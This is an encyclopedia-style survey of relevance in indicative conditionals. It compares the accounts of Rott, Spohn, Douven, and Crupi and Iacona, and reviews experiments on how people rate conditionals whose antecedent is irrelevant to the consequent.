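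According to *Conditionals and Inferential Connections* (Douven, Elqayam and colleagues, 2019), when we read "If the price of oil soars, Joe Biden will run for president in 2020", we look for a connection between the two and reject the conditional if we can't think of a credible one. They explain this by inferentialism, the view that a conditional is true only if one can infer its consequent from its antecedent. The inference need not be deductive. "If Alice and Bob are jogging together again, they have patched things up" may be true because a reconciliation best explains the jogging, even though they might be meeting to discuss business.

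The idea that P must be connected to A goes back to the Stoics. Some of its defenders required that A be deducible from P, so that "if P, then A" is true only if P cannot be true while A is false. Crupi and Iacona show in *Conditionals: Inferentialism Explicated* that this gives the wrong results. It makes "If Real Madrid loses its first ten matches, the club will sack its coach" false, because the club might keep him, and it makes "If Real Madrid loses its first ten matches, 5 + 5 = 10" true. Recent theories therefore require a connection weaker than deduction.

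### Rott's relevant Ramsey test

In 1986 Hans Rott proposed adding a second condition to the Ramsey test. On his version, a person accepts "if P, then A" when A is in K*P but not in K*not-P. In terms of an ordering, B(A | P) holds and B(A | not-P) does not. The first detective's belief "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" passes this test, because she does not suspect the gardener if the butler is guilty. The Chelsea conditional fails, because the person in that example expects a head whether or not Chelsea wins.

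The second condition makes a difference only when the person already believes A. If she believes A given P but does not believe A outright, then A is false in some live world. P must be false there too, since otherwise that world would be among the most plausible P-worlds and she would not believe A given P. That world is therefore one of the most plausible worlds where P is false, so she does not believe A given not-P, and the second condition is met.

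If she already believes A, the conditional nearly always fails. If she doesn't also believe P, some of her live worlds are not-P-worlds, and these are the most plausible not-P-worlds. A is true in all of them, so she believes A given not-P, which is why the conditional fails. It passes only if she believes P and would give up A on supposing that P is false, like someone who thinks the match is off because it rained.

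This is too strict for Douven's pair. Here is a simple ranking for someone who thinks the coin is fair.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| There is a head in the first ten tosses. | 0 |
| The first ten tosses are tails, but there is a head later. | 1 |
| All 100,000 tosses are tails. | 5 |

Each row stands for some worlds where Chelsea wins and some where it doesn't. If she supposes that the first ten tosses are tails, the most plausible remaining worlds are at rank 1, so she still expects a head among the 100,000. The sensible conditional therefore fails Rott's test along with the strange one.

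### Reasons that make a belief firmer

Spohn avoids this result by comparing how firmly a person believes A under each supposition. Let the firmness of A given P be

firmness(A | P) = rank(not-A | P) − rank(A | P).

This number is positive if she believes A given P, negative if she disbelieves it, and 0 if she has no opinion. P is a reason for A when

firmness(A | P) > firmness(A | not-P).

If there is a head in the first ten tosses, no world without a head remains, so the firmness of "there is a head in the first 100,000" is infinite. If the first ten are all tails, its firmness is (5 − 1) − 0 = 4. A head in the first ten is therefore a reason to expect one in the first 100,000. The firmness is 5 whether or not Chelsea wins, so Chelsea's winning is irrelevant. Comparing firmness in this way separates Douven's two conditionals correctly.

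An ordering of worlds is enough to determine whether a person believes A given P, but not how much more firmly she believes A given P than given not-P. That comparison requires numbers, which ranks provide. Spohn considers this an important advantage of ranks over plausibility orderings and Lewis's spheres.

Reasons come in four kinds, depending on where the firmness starts and ends.

| Kind of reason | Attitude to A given not-P | Attitude to A given P |
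|---|---|---|
| supererogatory | believes A | believes A more firmly |
| sufficient | does not believe A | believes A |
| necessary | disbelieves A | does not disbelieve A |
| insufficient | disbelieves A | disbelieves A less firmly |

A head in the first ten tosses is a supererogatory reason, one that supports what the person would believe anyway. Rott's test requires a sufficient reason, so the sensible coin conditional fails it. The butler's innocence is both a sufficient and a necessary reason for the first detective to think the gardener did it. An insufficient reason does not lead to conditional belief. For example, finding the cook's fingerprints on the weapon might make a detective less sure that the cook is innocent, though she would still believe it. So someone who wants conditional beliefs to involve relevance should require both that B(A | P) holds and that P is a reason for A.

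If P is a reason for A, then A is also a reason for P, and not-P is a reason for not-A. Spohn uses this to explain why people who accept "if P, then A" often infer P from A, or not-A from not-P. Neither inference is valid, but if the conditional means that P is a reason for A, each premise gives some support to its conclusion.

### Raising the probability of A

Douven's own condition uses probabilities. A person may accept "if P, then A" when Pr(A | P) is above a threshold of at least 1/2 and

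Pr(A | P) > Pr(A).

The sensible coin conditional passes because, given a head in the first ten tosses, the probability of a head in the first 100,000 tosses rises to 1. The increase is tiny, since the probability was already 1 − 1/2^100,000, but any increase is enough. Chelsea winning doesn't change the probability, so the conditional about Chelsea fails.

Crupi and Iacona instead measure how much of the doubt about A is removed by P. When P raises the probability of A, their evidential conditional has the score

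(Pr(A | P) − Pr(A)) / (1 − Pr(A)),

and otherwise its score is 0. If A has probability 0.6, and 0.9 given P, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The sensible coin conditional scores 1, because a head in the first ten tosses removes all the remaining doubt, and the Chelsea conditional scores 0. Crupi and Iacona then define valid inference as Adams did, but with 1 minus this score as the uncertainty of a conditional.

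Contraposition, which fails for B(A | P), is valid on this definition. When the score is positive, we can rewrite it as

1 − Pr(P and not-A) / (Pr(P) × Pr(not-A)).

Contraposing replaces P with not-A and A with not-P, which leaves this expression unchanged. Ramsey's counterexample was the remark "If he came, he isn't here now," about a man missing from a meeting. It does not affect Crupi and Iacona's account, because his having come makes it less likely that he is absent now, so the original conditional already scores 0.

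### Inferences that fail

The first detective shows that a relevance requirement can violate Right Weakening, the rule that lets us replace a conditional's consequent with anything it entails. She believes "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", and the butler's innocence is a reason for this. If the gardener did it, the cook didn't, so by Right Weakening she should also accept "if the butler didn't do it, the cook didn't". This conditional fails Rott's test, because she believes the cook is innocent whether or not the butler did it. It also fails Spohn's, because the butler's innocence makes her less sure that the cook is innocent. The cook's guilt is impossible if the butler did it, but has a conditional rank of only 1 if he didn't.

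According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rott calls the failure of Right Weakening the hallmark of conditionals that require positive relevance. Theories that require relevance differ on which other rules hold.

| Rule | B(A given P) | Rott | Douven | Crupi and Iacona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Weakening | valid | fails | fails | fails |
| And | valid | valid | fails | valid |
| Or | valid | fails | fails | valid |
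| Cautious Monotonicity | valid | fails | fails | valid |
| Cautious Transitivity | valid | fails | fails | fails |
| Contraposition | fails | fails | fails | valid |

Modus ponens also fails on Douven's account, but because of the threshold, not the relevance condition. Spohn notes that nobody has yet fully worked out the logic of his positive relevance.

### False or only misleading?

Lassiter (2025), in *Explaining relevance and irrelevance in conditionals*, considers the assertion "if the Democrats won, Bill was angry". If the Democrats did win but Bill was angry about something else, people may feel that the conditional was false or that it was misleading. If it was only misleading, the problem was in asserting it, and there may be nothing wrong with believing it.

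One argument for this view is that the oddity disappears if we separate the two steps of the Ramsey test. If we first suppose that Chelsea wins, and then ask whether there will be a head in 100,000 tosses, the answer is obviously yes. The conditionals that caused trouble for Grice are different, because people reject those even in private.

People also use conditionals to deny relevance. Someone who says "even if it rains, Michael will still go outside for a smoke" has supposed that it rains and concluded that Michael will go out. She believes A given P, although she thinks rain makes no difference or makes A less likely. "He will come late whether or not it rains" expresses two such beliefs, one given rain and one given no rain. So believing A given P cannot require that P be relevant to A, though relevance may be part of what a plain "if" conveys.

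People also need these beliefs to act. Suppose the first detective must decide in advance whom to follow if the butler turns out to be innocent. It matters that she then expects the cook to be innocent too, even though the butler's innocence is no reason to think so.

Defenders of this view still have to explain why irrelevant conditionals sound odd, and Douven, Elqayam and colleagues complain that these defenders rarely describe the mechanism. In *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect*, Bourlier and colleagues (2023) offer one that is not specific to "if". Readers look for a connection between any two neighbouring clauses, and find the text incoherent if there is none. For example, someone who reads "John took the train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" infers that John went to visit his family, although neither sentence says so. Bourlier and colleagues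 also draw on the linguist Oswald Ducrot's idea that a speaker who supposes P and then affirms A must have had some purpose in supposing P.

In a 1962 experiment by Matalon, participants were slow to accept "if elephants are grey, then 2 + 2 = 4". One participant reasoned that everything is connected, so somebody might one day discover a link between arithmetic and the colour of elephants.

The dispute also affects the logic of conditionals. Lassiter (2022) points out in *Decomposing relevance in conditionals* that many theories make "if P, then A" true whenever P and A are both true. If relevance is part of the meaning of "if", those theories are wrong, because two truths can be unrelated.

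### Early experiments with cards

Psychologists first used ratings of conditionals to compare conditional probability with material implication. Skovgaard-Olsen, in *Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test*, summarises the results. In 2003 Oberauer and Wilhelm described packs of 2,000 cards with coloured letters and asked how probable conditionals like "if there is an A on a card, then it is red" were. Two of their packs had these proportions:

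| | 1,000 cards with an A, 900 of them red | 100 cards with an A, 90 of them red |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of red given an A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the material implication | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Probability of "an A and red" | 0.45 | 0.045 |

Most participants' answers followed the conditional probability, and a minority followed the probability of "an A and red". In later experiments of this kind, Evans and colleagues classified 58% of participants as following the conditional probability and 38% as following the conjunction, while Oberauer and colleagues found 70% and 18%. Answers matching the material implication were rare.

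Baratgin, Over and Politzer asked in 2013 whether conditionals about coloured chips were true, false or neither, and the results were less clear. 38.6% of responses followed de Finetti, treating a conditional with a false antecedent as neither true nor false. Another 35.6% treated the conditional as a conjunction, and 13.9% as a material implication.

These experiments are strong evidence against material implication as a description of how people judge conditionals, but they provide little evidence about relevance. Three studies published in 2007 and 2014 tested for an effect of relevance and found little or none, but at least two of them were poor tests. In one, P always raised the probability of A by a similar amount, between 0.23 and 0.32 compared with not-P. Another used made-up card frequencies, so participants had no expectations of their own about what was relevant to what.

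### The relevance effect

Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016), in *The relevance effect and conditionals*, used everyday stories instead. They recruited 577 people online in the United States, Britain and Australia, and analysed the answers of the 348 who met their criteria, which included being a native speaker of English and passing a comprehension check. Each participant read twelve stories. In one, Sophia is looking for a Christmas present for her 13-year-old son Tim, who loves live role-playing. Depending on the version, the antecedent raised the probability that Tim would be excited about his present (Sophia gives him part of an orc costume), lowered it (she buys him a Barbie doll) or left it unchanged (she regularly wears shoes).

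Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues asked participants to suppose the antecedent and rate how probable the consequent was, and then to rate the whole conditional. One group rated how probable "if P, then A" was, and another rated how acceptable it was. Two more groups did the same for "even if P, then still A". The researchers found no difference between the probability and acceptability ratings.

| | P raises the probability of A | P lowers it | P makes no difference |
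|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rating for each point of Pr(A given P) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Estimated rating when Pr(A given P) is 50% | 58.1% | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Estimated rating when Pr(A given P) is 100% | 97.3% | 63.4% | 46.3% |

When P supported A, people rated the conditional about as highly as they rated A on the supposition that P. When P was irrelevant, even people who were certain of A on that supposition rated the conditional below 50% on average. For "even if", the ratings rose by about 0.78 points in all three cases. A theory designed for "if" therefore predicted ratings of "even if" conditionals better than ratings of "if" conditionals.

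Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues conclude that people assume by default that P supports A, and rate the conditional lower when it doesn't. But individuals varied widely. When P was irrelevant to A, a minority's ratings still closely followed the probability of A given P, while others' ratings hardly depended on it.

*Inference strength predicts the probability of conditionals better than conditional probability does* (Douven, Elqayam and Mirabile, 2022) reports two experiments with 358 participants. Participants judged the probability of the conditional and the probability of A on the supposition that P. They were also asked to suppose P and rate how strongly they agreed that A then follows. This rating predicted the probability of the conditional better than the probability of A on the supposition that P did. One of the conditionals in which P was irrelevant to A was "if robots become shy,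 Ukraine will be allowed to join the EU".

### Irrelevant or incoherent?

The antecedent about shy robots is irrelevant to its consequent, and it is also hard to imagine why anyone would mention the two together. Lassiter and Li (2024), in *Pragmatic intrusion in probability judgment*, tried to separate these two features. They used ten bizarre conditionals from the 2022 study and ten ordinary ones. One ordinary conditional said that Alicia stayed dry in a sudden shower if she had her umbrella. About half the time, participants first read a sentence that removed the usual connection, in this case by saying that Alicia's umbrella was broken. The antecedent then makes no difference, but the conditional is still a coherent thing to say.

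Their test uses the fact that the probability of A is a weighted average of Pr(A | P) and Pr(A | not-P), so it cannot be higher than both. If people's ratings of conditionals follow conditional probabilities, they should not rate A above both "if P, then A" and "if not-P, then A". With 100 participants divided among three tasks, Lassiter and Li found these average ratings for the bizarre items:

| | A | A with P | A with not-P |
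|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the conditional | 51.9 | 26.7 | 22.1 |
| Supposing the antecedent, then rating A | 53.2 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

The ratings of conditionals are far too low to be conditional probabilities, but the ratings given on a supposition are almost exactly right. Lassiter and Li found no consistent drop in ratings for the coherent items with a broken connection. Only one of the ten clearly broke the rule, and it also did so in the supposing task, which suggests a fault in the item. They conclude that incoherence, not irrelevance, lowers the ratings.

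This is good evidence against the simplest form of inferentialism, which predicts low ratings for both kinds of irrelevant conditional. But only about 40 people rated conditionals, and the explanation assumes that incoherence affects ratings of conditionals without affecting ratings on a supposition. The explanation also fits some of the 2016 results better than others. A conditional about Sophia's shoes and Tim's excitement is incoherent in much the same way as the one about robots. "If Sophia buys a Barbie doll for Tim, he will be excited about his present" is coherent, yet people marked down conditionals of this kind too. Perhaps they expected an "even" or a "still", but the umbrella experiment did not test this.

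Bourlier and colleagues compared "if P, then A" with "P and A" and with the two clauses as separate sentences. Fifty French speakers read eight pairs of clauses in all three forms and said whether "as a result", "despite this" or neither captured what they understood. The first analysis was inconclusive because "and" rules out some connections. For instance, "the vase broke and someone dropped it" cannot mean that the vase broke because someone dropped it. Once the researchers left out the pairs with this problem, a model that did not include the form of the sentence fitted the answers best. So people seem to look for connections between clauses in much the same way with or without "if". However, the researchers decided to exclude these pairs only after seeing the data, and they asked how people understood the sentences, not whether they believed them.

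In a 2017 experiment, Krzyżanowska, Collins and Hahn found evidence to the contrary. Participants found some dialogues sensible when the two remarks shared a topic but neither supported the other. They did not find the matching conditionals sensible. Bourlier and colleagues reply that a dialogue can present two remarks as parallels or contrasts, which a conditional cannot do.

### Ratings and norms for belief

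Both sides accept that people give low ratings to many conditionals in which P is irrelevant to A, but they disagree about whether the low ratings reflect the meaning of "if". Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues point out that defenders of conditional probability had used the same kind of rating to argue against material implication. Those defenders cannot dismiss the low ratings as a matter of conversation rather than meaning without explaining why the earlier ratings should count.

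That is a fair demand, but an experiment in Fugard, Pfeifer and Mayerhofer's *Probabilistic theories of reasoning need pragmatics too* (2011) suggests that everyone needs some explanation of this sort. Lassiter and Li report that most participants gave probability 1 to "if the card shows a 2, it shows an even number", but probability 0 to "if the card shows a 2, it shows a 2 or a 4". The second conditional could not be false, and its antecedent is relevant to its consequent, since learning that the card shows a 2 makes it certain that it shows a 2 or a 4. It passes the tests of Rott, Spohn and Douven, and gets the highest possible score on Crupi and Iacona's account. The participants seem to have rated it 0 because it is pointless to say.

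Ratings can therefore refute a theory of how people use "if", provided the experiment controls for such effects, but they don't establish how confident a person ought to be. In the pack with 100 A cards, a participant who gives "if there is an A on a card, then it is red" a probability of 0.045 is giving the probability that a card has an A and is red, as a sizeable minority do. But if someone draws a card with an A from that pack, the participant should still be 90% confident that it is red.

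The same goes for relevance. Someone may rate the Chelsea conditional at 40% because it is such an odd thing to say. If Chelsea then wins, that person should still be almost certain that 100,000 tosses will include a head, and would be foolish to bet against it.
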